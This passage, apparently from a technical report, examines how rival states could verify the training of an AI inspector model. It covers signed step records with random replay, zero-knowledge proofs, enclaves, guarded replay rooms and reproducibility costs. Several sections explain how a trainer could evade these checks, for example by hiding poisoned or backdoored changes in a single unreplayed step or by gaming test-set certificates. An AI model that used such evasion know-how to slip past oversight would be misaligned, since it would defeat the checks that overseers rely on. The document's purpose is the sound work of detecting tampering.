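1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
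2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a pseudorandom number from the record and a secret. In the main tests, this selected about 1% of steps for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it repeats the step with the declared training program. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the result and switches to a new signing key.

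The verifier later checks this chain of signed records. It doesn't need a GPU, and in the tests a single processor core was enough.

The fingerprint has to be quick to compute because the program calculates it at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. If it recorded only the sum of a row of three weights, changing one weight would change the sum. The trainer would have to change at least two weights to keep the sum the same, for instance by adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from another. If the program records l suitable combinations of a row instead of one sum, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

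In the chain, the fingerprint of the weights after each step must equal the fingerprint before the next, so the verifier can detect a swap between steps without replaying any training. However, the trainer could also declare the agreed batch and compute the update from another one, which only a replay of that step would expose. If the verifier replays 1% of steps, a single false step has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

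### What the tests showed

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion parameters, using up to two GPUs. For the largest model, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. That is a small overhead for a record of every step, but the tests used far fewer GPUs than a cluster has.

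They also added, removed and replaced training sequences. With 1% of steps replayed, the system detected these changes almost every time once there were enough of them to be a plausible poisoning attack. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to catch by random replay. A trainer who put all the changes into one step would have only a 1% chance of being caught.

In another test, the researchers attacked the fingerprint itself. They adjusted an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters to change its predictions on chosen sequences, while trying to keep its fingerprint and ordinary predictions unchanged. The fingerprint exposed all the altered models they report. They also gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data, and it failed. They describe this as minimal red-teaming and did not conduct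 a full professional security audit.

### What the security argument assumes

The proof covers a different version of the system from the one Liu and Sharma timed. It assumes that a cryptographic proof shows the signing program ran correctly. To save time, the version they timed instead uses a program with its keys hidden in deliberately confusing code. This program runs on the trainer's computer, and the trainer must be unable to extract the keys, alter the program or imitate it.

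That is a poor assumption for an inspector, though it may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard. A state can put its best code-breakers to work on a machine it owns, and if they extract the keys, they can sign any history they like. The fast version also runs in the same environment as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there "best-effort".

Another assumption is that each run gets only one attempt. If A could abort and restart a run whenever the draw selected a false step, replay would not deter cheating. The verifier must therefore count an aborted run as a failure, which penalizes an honest trainer whose machines crash. The system also does not verify the starting weights, but this is not a problem for rivals who compute them from the joint seed.

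Even if all the assumptions hold, the proven protection against a single false step is very weak. Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, Liu and Sharma prove that a record with m false steps passes with a probability of at most

(1 − p · g/N)^m

where p is the share of steps replayed, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change must alter to escape the fingerprint. Take a model with 2 billion weights, p = 1% and, for illustration, g = 1,000. The guaranteed chance of catching one false step is then one in 200 million.

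This is the worst case, in which the trainer has found a harmful change that the fingerprint misses and that alters as few weights as possible. The attack experiments suggest that such a change is hard to find, but a state could search much longer. Rivals can remove the problem by comparing a full hash of the weights whenever they replay a step. This raises the chance of catching one false step, but only to p, or 1%.

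### Searching the record for a text

Liu and Sharma's program also stores a hash of every short run of neighbouring tokens in each batch. A verifier can check whether the trainer declared a certain passage by hashing it in the same way and searching the record for a match. The presence or absence of a match is evidence of whether the passage was included.

Both answers concern exact wording. If the trainer replaces a word in every run of tokens, or translates the passage, the search finds nothing even though the model has learned the same content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set an "inherently fuzzy concept" for similar reasons and argues that definitions should also account for where data came from and how developers processed them.

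Rivals who share the data can avoid most of this difficulty, because the specification lists every permitted text and they don't need to search for forbidden ones. B computes the hash that each batch should have and compares it with the record, and any difference counts as a breach. The search is more useful to an outsider who doesn't have the data. Either check covers only the batches the trainer declared, so replay is needed to show that the trainer used nothing else.

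### Were the listed data used, and was anything else?

The methods differ most in how well they rule out undeclared data.

| Method | Were the listed data used? | Was anything else used? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of every step | Settles it | Settles it |
| Exact replay of a random sample | Settles it for the replayed steps | Settles it for the replayed steps, but usually misses one false step elsewhere |
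| Memory tests on every stretch | Good evidence, with omissions of 5% or more detected in tests | Finds only large or unusual additions, through the distance between checkpoints |
| Signed record with 1% replay | Shows which batches the trainer declared, and proves their use only in replayed steps | Finds additions spread over many steps, but misses a single false step 99% of the time |

Exact replay answers both questions together, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what the trainer might have added.

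If B can't replay everything, it should start with post-training, which has only 2,000 steps in the sample specification and shapes most of the inspector's conduct. The memory tests can't help with post-training steps that use reinforcement learning, because Choi and colleagues' protocol requires data that exist before training starts. B should next replay the last part of pre-training in full, because later training is least likely to weaken a change made there, and then choose the remaining checks at random from the earlier steps.

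Under this plan, a single false step early in pre-training would probably still go unnoticed. Some backdoors survive further training, so B can't assume that such a step is harmless. Several verifiers could close this gap by dividing the steps among themselves. Donaghy and colleagues made this possible for Open-1B by publishing a hash for every step. The verifiers would have to assign every step to someone, because independent random samples would overlap and leave some steps unchecked.

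## Checking a run whose data or weights must stay secret

All the checks so far require State B to see the data and checkpoints of the steps it replays. State A may have good reasons to refuse. Real logs are probably the best examples for teaching an inspector to tell permitted military work from forbidden work, but A's logs show what its laboratories are building. B could sign a hash of those logs without reading them, but it could not tell whether A had planted something among them.

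The finished weights can be as sensitive as the data. Anyone who holds them can privately test disguised logs until the inspector outputs "compliant", then use the same disguise in a real inspection. The weights may also reveal A's logs, because a trained model can memorise sensitive examples and leak them (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *zkLLMPoT*).

If the weights must be kept secret only from outsiders, A and B can replay the run openly between themselves and publish only hashes. They need other methods when A has to hide something from B.

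### How to prove a training step without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a calculation on hidden numbers is correct without revealing anything else about the numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the calculation is the training run, so the verifier learns that weights with a certain hash came from data with a certain hash by the agreed procedure.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZKAudit that works as follows:

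1. The trainer commits to every training example. Training starts from random weights or from a public model.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order of the data.
3. For each batch, the trainer proves that one training step turns the old weights into the new ones.
4. The trainer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The third step is the difficult one. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they have no fractions and no built-in rounding. ZKAudit therefore multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.500 becomes 500, a gradient of 0.2 becomes 200 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10. Multiplying the gradient by the learning rate gives 2,000, which the program has to divide by 1,000 to return to the same scale as the weight. The result is 2, and subtracting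 it from 500 gives a new weight of 498, which represents 0.498.

To prove that it divided and rounded correctly, the trainer shows that the hidden numbers satisfy

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

where a is the number to divide, c is the divisor, b is the rounded result and r is a remainder. Here a is 2,000, c is 1,000 and b is 2, so the left side is 5,000 and r is 1,000. If the trainer claimed that b was 3, r would have to be −1,000, and if it claimed 1, r would have to be 3,000. Neither is allowed. Other operations need similar equations. For example, c is the larger of a and b if (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and neither bracket is negative.

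A coarse scale can stop the model from learning. With a learning rate of 0.001, the product in the example would be 200, which rounds to 0 after the division, so the weight would never change. A finer scale avoids this but makes proving slower. On an image classifier, raising ZKAudit's scale factor from 4,096 to 32,768 increased the proving time for one training step on one image from 47.5 to 328 seconds.

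One training step produces an enormous number of such equations. The trainer encodes the hidden numbers as polynomials, commits to them, and shows that the equations hold at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at very few points, so a single false number causes an error at almost every point the verifier might check. A few checks can therefore cover every operation in a step. A verifier who instead replays randomly chosen steps will usually miss a single false step.

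To link the steps, the trainer uses the commitment to the weights after one step as the starting point of the next. The verifier could then check one proof per step. In Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the verifier only has to check the last proof.

Some proof systems need a setup step that computes public values from a secret. The secret must then be destroyed, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. ZKAudit can use values that more than 75 participants produced together, which are safe if at least one of them was honest. It can also use a method that needs no such secret, which would be the better choice for two rival states.

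### What researchers have proved so far

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers. Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) is a system for neural networks that compresses the proof across examples, layers and training steps, and runs on a GPU. ZKAudit and Kaizen followed in 2024.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) includes VeriLoRA, the largest demonstration of a training step, in its survey of earlier work. VeriLoRA proves LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

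| System | Model | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 72 seconds to train on 262,144 examples and prove it, 350 MB proof |
| zkDL, 2023 | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step on 64 examples |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 47.5 to 328 seconds per step on one image, 9 kB proof |
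| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step, proof of 1.4 to 1.6 MB |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | Language model, 13 billion weights, few of them trained | About 250 seconds per step |

The figures from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, and they are hard to compare because the teams used different networks, batch sizes and machines. When Liang and colleagues ran Garg and colleagues' program on their own hardware, the proof took 10 minutes and committing to the weights took another hour.

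These systems are much too slow to prove an inspector's pre-training. At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years, and that speed is for a network over a hundred times smaller than Open-1B. Post-training is more feasible, since VeriLoRA, at 250 seconds per step, could prove 2,000 steps in just under six days. A could therefore keep its secret logs out of pre-training, let B replay pre-training openly, and prove only a short fine-tuning phase. That phase would have to be LoRA on a fixed set of examples, because VeriLoRA doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

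All five systems prove calculations done in whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally use floating-point numbers. Parties who plan to use such a proof should specify the same whole-number arithmetic for the training. Otherwise, A would prove the origin of one set of weights and deliver a slightly different one. In tests on small image classifiers and recommender systems, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lost little or no accuracy by using whole-number arithmetic.

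Liang and colleagues report much shorter proving times for much larger models, but their proof covers only the finished model's test score. It can't replace a check of the training run, although the system's name stands for "proof of training". The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the hidden model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, based on adding up separate measurements for each kind of operation.

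### Proving random snapshots of a large run

Baker and colleagues estimate that a full zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed avoiding most of that cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. They designed the scheme for companies that pre-train models with hundreds of billions of weights and keep their data, weights and architecture secret.

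1. Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The trainer publishes these hashes in a chain, so it can't change them later.
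4. Devices called network taps hash the traffic between the trainer's machines. Preferably the verifier owns them.
5. The verifier picks a step, a layer and some of the numbers in it. The trainer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the calculation on its GPUs, and proves that the chosen numbers match both the published hashes and the agreed procedure.

The taps are needed because the trainer produces all the other evidence and could invent a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never took place. The taps also show how many times the machines exchanged gradients, which the verifier can compare with the declared number of steps.

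Most of the savings come from the last step, where the proof program checks a sample of the GPUs' results instead of repeating the training calculation. It checks them with equations that reproduce floating-point rounding. For a large matrix multiplication, it checks 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about one in 10²⁰.

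Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 405 billion weights and a $100 million training budget, checking a single operation would cost about $12. Proving a whole training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. They suggest 10,610 checks of various sizes over a 100,000-step run, which would cost about $326,000 in total.

### Measurements and targets in the snapshot proposal

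Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the system, but they measured how much making training deterministic slows it down, using a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192 tokens. They also found that when a single layer is split across the GPUs of one machine, the available deterministic settings cut the speed of communication between the GPUs by 64 to 89%. They propose writing new software for this case.

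The proving times and prices are estimates, as are the total extra cost to the trainer (2 to 10% of the training budget) and the time needed to develop a deployable prototype (36 months). The paper lists 13 open problems, including building devices that can hash network traffic at full speed and matching that traffic to the numbers in the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation that produces the gradients, to be the riskiest part of their scheme. They say nobody has demonstrated one for a network with at least a million weights, which is true only for the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. zkDL and Kaizen proved backpropagation for 10 million weights with whole numbers. If a floating-point proof turned out to be impossible, the scheme would need a redesign.

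The scheme is better suited to enforcing limits on computation than to protecting an inspector. Seven random checks have a 99% chance of catching a trainer who secretly uses twice the declared amount of data. But if A corrupts a single step, all 10,610 checks would miss it 89% of the time, even if each check fell on a different step and could expose any fault in that step. The scheme also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

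Hardware faults would also complicate the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, at least ten times the rate assumed earlier for the inspector. They expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size and have no test to distinguish them from deliberate changes.

Rivals could avoid part of the difficulty by training with integers. There is a fast test for matrix multiplication, called Freivalds' algorithm, that works only if the arithmetic is exact. To check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

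A · (B · r) = C · r

This needs far fewer multiplications than computing the product again. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), both sides equal (63, 143). If the trainer changes the 22 to 23, the right side becomes (65, 143) and the test fails. If r is chosen at random from a large range, the test will almost certainly catch even one wrong entry, which a sample of 4,605 entries would probably miss.

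With floating-point numbers, the two sides round differently, so the test would reject honest results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that 8-bit integer training would solve this problem, but that no leading model uses it throughout pre-training. Open-1B already does most of its multiplication with 8-bit integers, so an inspector built similarly would be a good candidate for this test.

### Why a valid certificate can still mislead

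Even a flawless proof covers only the statement the parties chose to prove. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify properties such as a hidden model's accuracy or fairness. They defeated many of these schemes without breaking the cryptography.

Most of the schemes certify how a model behaves on one fixed set of test data, and users assume it behaves the same way on other data of the same kind. A dishonest provider can design the training data to exploit this assumption. In one experimental attack, a model had a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on the test set but got less than 30% right on fresh examples from the same source.

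They recommend a stricter definition of security, under which a certificate must also hold for new data from the same source. They provide a general template for such protocols and prove that it meets the definition.

The order of events matters here, as it does when choosing which steps to replay. Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't prepare the model for those texts. Rivals who test a hidden inspector should follow the same order. Fresh tests would expose a model that fails on most new data, but not one with a well-hidden trigger.

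Proving that the training followed the agreed procedure isn't enough if the data stay hidden, because a trainer can follow the procedure perfectly on data designed to do harm. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system, ZKAudit, does not protect against poisoned data.

B can reduce this risk by asking questions about the hidden data. In ZKAudit, the trainer first commits to the data and weights, and the verifier then sends a program. The trainer runs the program on the committed data and weights, publishes the result, and proves that the result is correct. For instance, B could ask whether any log labelled "compliant" contains a breach that an agreed rule can detect.

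This helps B only if B can guess what A might have planted. It also lets B spy, since the answer to a question such as "does any log mention this reactor?" would give away what A wants to hide. The parties would have to agree in advance which kinds of question B may ask and how much each answer may reveal.

### Training inside a protected part of the chip

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a chip that runs a program so that other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change what happens inside. The chip hashes the program when it starts. It can then sign a statement containing this hash and hashes of the data, the settings and the final weights. B can check the signature without seeing the files.

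The prototype by Aguirre and Millet uses a simpler component, the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The prototype produces a certificate that ties the finished weights to the machine's software, the training procedure and the data. It works only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it doesn't yet show how to keep the data secret. No outside party has audited it.

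B can trust the signature only as far as it trusts the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and uses its own root key to certify that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who controls the root key could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. They could then use an ordinary program to sign any training history, and B would see a valid signature.

If the chip came from an American company, a Chinese verifier would have to believe that the US government could not get the company to issue a false certificate. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. The two states can't solve this by examining the chip together. Cankaya describes an attack in which researchers changed only the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture. Because the layout stayed the same, the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron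 microscope.

Arms control experts have faced the same problem for three decades. Their attempts to build electronics that both sides could trust succeeded only for extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya, who also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

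The trainer also has the machine in its own building. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that extract secrets from widely used enclaves by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. A state could carry out such an attack in private and take as long as it needed.

An enclave may still be a useful extra obstacle, especially against a company or a disloyal employee. Between rival states, it should not be the only evidence of how the inspector was trained.

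### Replaying the run in a jointly guarded room

B could also replay the steps on its own computers if those computers stood in a room from which they could send out nothing but the result. Cankaya has designed such a room for checking random samples of a data centre's work. Applied to the training of an inspector, it would work like this:

1. A, B and a third party each install a small cluster in a sealed room on A's premises. The clusters use different hardware and software, and the room has no connection to the outside except through monitored links.
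2. B sends in the numbers of the steps it wants to replay, through a link that carries signals in one direction only.
3. A supplies the data and checkpoints. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused glass fibres, send identical copies to all three clusters.
4. Each cluster compares the files with A's earlier commitments and replays the steps.
5. If all three reach the same verdict, it leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

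Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A's main concern is that B's cluster will smuggle out secrets, for example in the brightness or timing of the light signal. The verdict therefore passes through a device that A controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light with different timing. A splitter returns a copy to B's cluster, so B can check that A hasn't changed the verdict.

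B may not be able to make chips that are both fast and trustworthy. Cankaya proposes pairing a simple computer that B trusts with fast, untrusted commercial chips. The simple computer sends the chips the inputs but withholds the result that A claimed, so a tampered chip can't just repeat it. The simple computer then compares the chips' result with A's.

Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. Cankaya mentions two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse a warhead's radiation and show the inspectors only whether it passes. An AI cluster is far more complicated than either system, and nobody has built the room Cankaya describes. It is still unclear, for instance, how to install and power the clusters securely.

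The room would also need stricter protection than an ordinary data centre, because a leak of even a few bits could matter. B's cluster could give a wrong verdict to cause a disagreement, and each such fault would send B one bit. The parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

Cankaya expects a room that replays random samples of a run to need as few as three racks of servers. Replaying a whole pre-training run there would take three large clusters. The parties can avoid needing those clusters by using A's secret logs only in the last 2,000 steps. B can then replay everything before that openly on its own machines, leaving only post-training for the room, which has few enough steps to replay in full.

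B's cluster can read the secret logs inside the room, which is a major advantage over signing a hash of unknown files. B can send in a program that searches the logs for planted examples and reports only whether it found any. A should be able to inspect the program before it runs, but only after A has committed to the logs.

The parties could also carry out post-training in the room. The finished weights would stay there and only their hash would leave, so neither A nor B could practise on the inspector to find its weaknesses. A zero-knowledge proof can't offer this protection, because the trainer has to know the weights to prove anything about them. The inspector would also have to run in such rooms, since copying the weights to an ordinary server would remove the protection.

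The table assumes that A trains the inspector and B verifies it.

| Option | What it hides | Whom or what the parties must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Data and weights from B. ZKAudit reveals the architecture. | B trusts the mathematics, the proof software and any shared setup. | Under 1 second to 15 minutes per step for 10 million weights, and about 250 seconds for LoRA with 13 billion |
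| Proofs of random snapshots | Data, weights and architecture from B | B trusts the mathematics and the network taps, and accepts that a lone false step will probably escape. | An estimated 2 to 10% of the training budget. Nobody has built it. |
| Trusted execution environment | Data and weights from B, and from A's own staff if the enclave holds | B trusts the chip maker, the chip maker's government and the physical protection of the machine. | Suitable chips and guards. Aguirre and Millet report no figure for the slowdown. |
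| Jointly guarded room | Data from B's staff, and the weights from both sides if post-training takes place there | Each side trusts its own cluster, the optical parts it has inspected and the guards. | Three clusters and permanent guarding. Nobody has built it. |

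## What re-running costs, worked through on Open-1B

If both sides can see the data and the weights, the simplest check is to re-run the training, and they don't need cryptographic proofs or guarded rooms. The cost of re-running depends mostly on how much training slows down when it has to be reproducible bit for bit. Open-1B has the most complete public measurements of that slowdown for a whole pre-training run.

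### The run and its audit tool

Gensyn rented six machines from Google Cloud, each with eight H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Donaghy and colleagues used these 48 GPUs to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training and the rest were lost to failures and other engineering problems.

The batches grew from 3.1 million tokens at the start to 4.7 million for most of the training and 9.4 million for the last tenth. A typical step took 28 seconds in the main phase and 47 seconds at the end. Each GPU hashed its share of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step, and the cluster saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Gensyn published the checkpoints with the data, the training code and a program that lets anyone audit a step on a single device.

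To audit a step from the main phase, the program does the following:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from just before the step.
2. It rebuilds the 288 small batches that the cluster processed in that step, each with four texts of 4,096 tokens.
3. It processes the six small batches that belonged to the first GPU, then the six that belonged to the second, and so on up to the 48th. It adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.
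4. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

A single device could not hold 48 full sets of gradients in memory, so the program adds each set to a running total as soon as it is ready. It moves to disk any totals it doesn't need yet.

Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify individual steps until they have covered the whole run. There appears to be no public count of the steps outsiders have certified so far. If volunteers choose steps at random, 80,957 audits would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, and covering every step would take about 960,000 audits.

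All the measurements come from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in repeatable computing. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, bets on Gensyn's online markets are settled by AI models that give bitwise-identical results, and traders pay a fee on every trade. Gensyn is unlikely to have exaggerated its success, because the slowdowns it reports are large, but a rival should repeat the measurements before basing a budget on them.

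### What repeatability did to the speed

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with PyTorch, using the same architecture, data and batch size. The table gives the speed in tokens per second, with the slowdown relative to PyTorch in brackets.

| Software | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Repeatable, mostly 8-bit, no hashing | 42,100 (6.8×) | 217,500 (5.2×) |
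| Repeatable, mostly 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 (7.2×) | 169,400 (6.7×) |
| Repeatable, 16-bit, no hashing | 23,600 (12.2×) | 129,100 (8.8×) |

Donaghy and colleagues summarise repeatable training as taking about five times as long as optimised PyTorch. That figure leaves out hashing, which an audit needs. The released run hashed every step, so it took 6.7 times as long.

The slowdown in the table shrinks as the cluster grows because Google's machines exchanged gradients over a fairly slow network. PyTorch finishes its calculations quickly and then spends more of each step waiting for that network, so it gains less from extra machines. On a faster network, the slowdown would probably stay closer to the 6.8 times measured on one machine.

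Some of the overhead should be easy to remove. Hashing takes about six seconds per step because the GPUs first copy everything to the host computer's memory. Without hashing, the six machines processed 217,400 tokens per second instead of 169,400. Donaghy and colleagues call hashing the largest target for improvement and expect to eliminate nearly all of its overhead by doing it on the GPUs. They see room for other optimisations but give no figures for them.

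Rivals could save most of the hashing time without new software. A verifier that plans to replay the whole run only needs a hash at each checkpoint, because any error between two checkpoints would normally show up in the second one. Hashing once every 100 steps would add an average of 0.06 seconds per step, and training would have taken about 21 days instead of nearly 28. A mismatch would require one extra replay of the steps between those two checkpoints.

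The slowdown also depends on the number of machines. Adding up the gradients in a fixed order took 1.6 times as long as NVIDIA's ordinary method on four machines, but 3.5 times as long on six. The fixed tree of additions works best when the number of machines is a power of two, so a trainer who can choose between six machines and eight should choose eight.

### What it did to the model

The 8-bit arithmetic made the run affordable but also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats (the usual unit of loss) higher than that of the same model trained in PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. This means that Open-1B assigns the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average.

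The gap is as large as Open-1B's entire improvement over the last seven eighths of its training. Its loss on texts it had not trained on fell from 2.78 after 50 billion tokens to 2.58 after 400 billion.

The slowdown also limited how much data the model was trained on. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B used. It averaged 61.5 across ten standard tasks, compared with 50.1 for Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the shorter training to the overhead and a lack of resources. With PyTorch, the same cluster could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens in the same time.

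The parties could avoid the 8-bit format by training with repeatable 16-bit arithmetic, but this is slower by a further factor of about 1.7 on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to the number format, but no published run shows whether switching to 16-bit would close it completely.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

These options are easiest to compare in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. The Open-1B run used 48 GPUs for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours.

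The estimates below assume that an H100 costs $3 an hour, which is a reasonable rate for a large customer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. For shorter rentals, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 and cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), and at that price the estimates would double.

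The time for a replay follows from the speed on one machine. Eight GPUs process 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, so one GPU should manage about 5,260. A main-phase step has 4,718,592 tokens and would take

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds

or about 15 minutes. A step from the last tenth of the run would take half an hour. Donaghy and colleagues do not report replay times for a single H100, a laptop or a consumer GPU, so an auditor should time a few steps before planning around this estimate.

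| Task | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| The Open-1B run, including interruptions | 34,000 | $102,000 |
| The same training in ordinary PyTorch | 4,700 | $14,000 |
| Replaying one main-phase step | 0.25 | $0.75 |
| Replaying 100 steps between two checkpoints | 25 | $75 |
| Replaying 1% of the run as eight whole stretches | 200 | $600 |
| Replaying 1% of the run as 810 separate steps | 7,900 | $24,000 |
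| Replaying every step | 21,100 | $63,000 |

Replaying every step takes about a third less GPU time than the original run, because a single GPU doesn't wait for other machines and, in this estimate, doesn't hash each step. One H100 would need about 2.4 years, but each stretch between two checkpoints can run separately, so 810 GPUs could replay the whole run in about two days. To keep pace with the trainer and catch errors early, a verifier would need 32 H100s, compared with the trainer's 48.

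### Why a small random sample can be expensive

The two rows for a 1% replay differ by a factor of about 40 because checkpoints exist only every 100 steps. To check step 61,804, the verifier has to start from the checkpoint at step 61,800 and recompute everything in between, which for a step like 61,899 means recomputing almost 100 steps.

A verifier therefore has to recompute a step if it has chosen that step or any later one before the next checkpoint. If it chooses a share p of the steps and the checkpoints are k steps apart, the share of the run it has to recompute is on average

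1 − (1/k) · [(1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^k]

For p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 37%. With a checkpoint every ten steps, it falls to 5%.

More frequent checkpoints need more storage. Open-1B stores each weight in two bytes and each of the optimizer's two running averages in four, so a checkpoint takes ten bytes per weight, or about 16 gigabytes. The roughly 810 checkpoints take up 13 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would take 130 terabytes, and saving one at every step would take 1.3 petabytes.

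The trainer can also regenerate the missing states on request. If it has committed to a hash of the full state at every step, the verifier can check each state it receives and replay only the steps it chose, using about 200 GPU-hours. But the trainer then has to recompute more than a third of the run. For a model of this size, a full replay is the better choice, because it leaves no step unchecked and takes less than three times as many GPU-hours as the separate 1% sample.

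### Assumptions for three inspectors

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate larger runs. Training takes about

C = 6 · N · D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model multiplies and adds once per weight to make its prediction, which is two operations. Working out the gradients takes about four more.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and PyTorch reached 40.5% of that speed in Donaghy and colleagues' test on one machine. At 40%, a GPU-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The rule gives about 2,700 GPU-hours for Open-1B's training in PyTorch on one machine, which is close enough to the 3,100 given by the measured speed for a first budget.

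The estimates for repeatable training multiply the ordinary cost by seven, consistent with the slowdowns of 6.7 to 7.2 times measured with hashing. No one has measured this factor on a much larger model. Larger matrices could reduce it, but splitting a model across many machines could raise it.

The three inspectors are as follows:

- **A fine-tuned open model** with 8 billion weights. It trains for 2,000 steps of 500,000 tokens, or 1 billion tokens in total.
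- **A model with 30 billion weights trained from scratch** on 6 trillion tokens. That is 200 tokens per weight, slightly fewer than Open-1B had.
- **A frontier-scale model** with 400 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens. The number of tokens matches that of MAI-Thinking-1, a model from Microsoft AI (2026). The number of weights is a guess, since the leading developers rarely publish it, and a real frontier model could be several times as expensive.

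### Three budgets

Each cell gives the cost with ordinary software, then the cost with repeatable software. All figures include the trainer's own run.

| | Fine-tune, 8 billion | From scratch, 30 billion | Frontier scale, 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | 4.8 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours for one run | 33 / 230 | 750,000 / 5.3 million | 50 million / 350 million |
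| One run, no check | $100 / $700 | $2.3 million / $15.8 million | $150 million / $1.05 billion |
| One run and 1% replay | $101 / $707 | $2.3 million / $15.9 million | $152 million / $1.06 billion |
| One run and full replay | $200 / $1,400 | $4.5 million / $31.5 million | $300 million / $2.1 billion |
| Two runs | $200 / $1,400 | $4.5 million / $31.5 million | $300 million / $2.1 billion |
| Size of one checkpoint | 80 GB | 300 GB | 4 TB |

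The 1% replay covers whole stretches between checkpoints. With separate steps it could cost far more, as it does for Open-1B.

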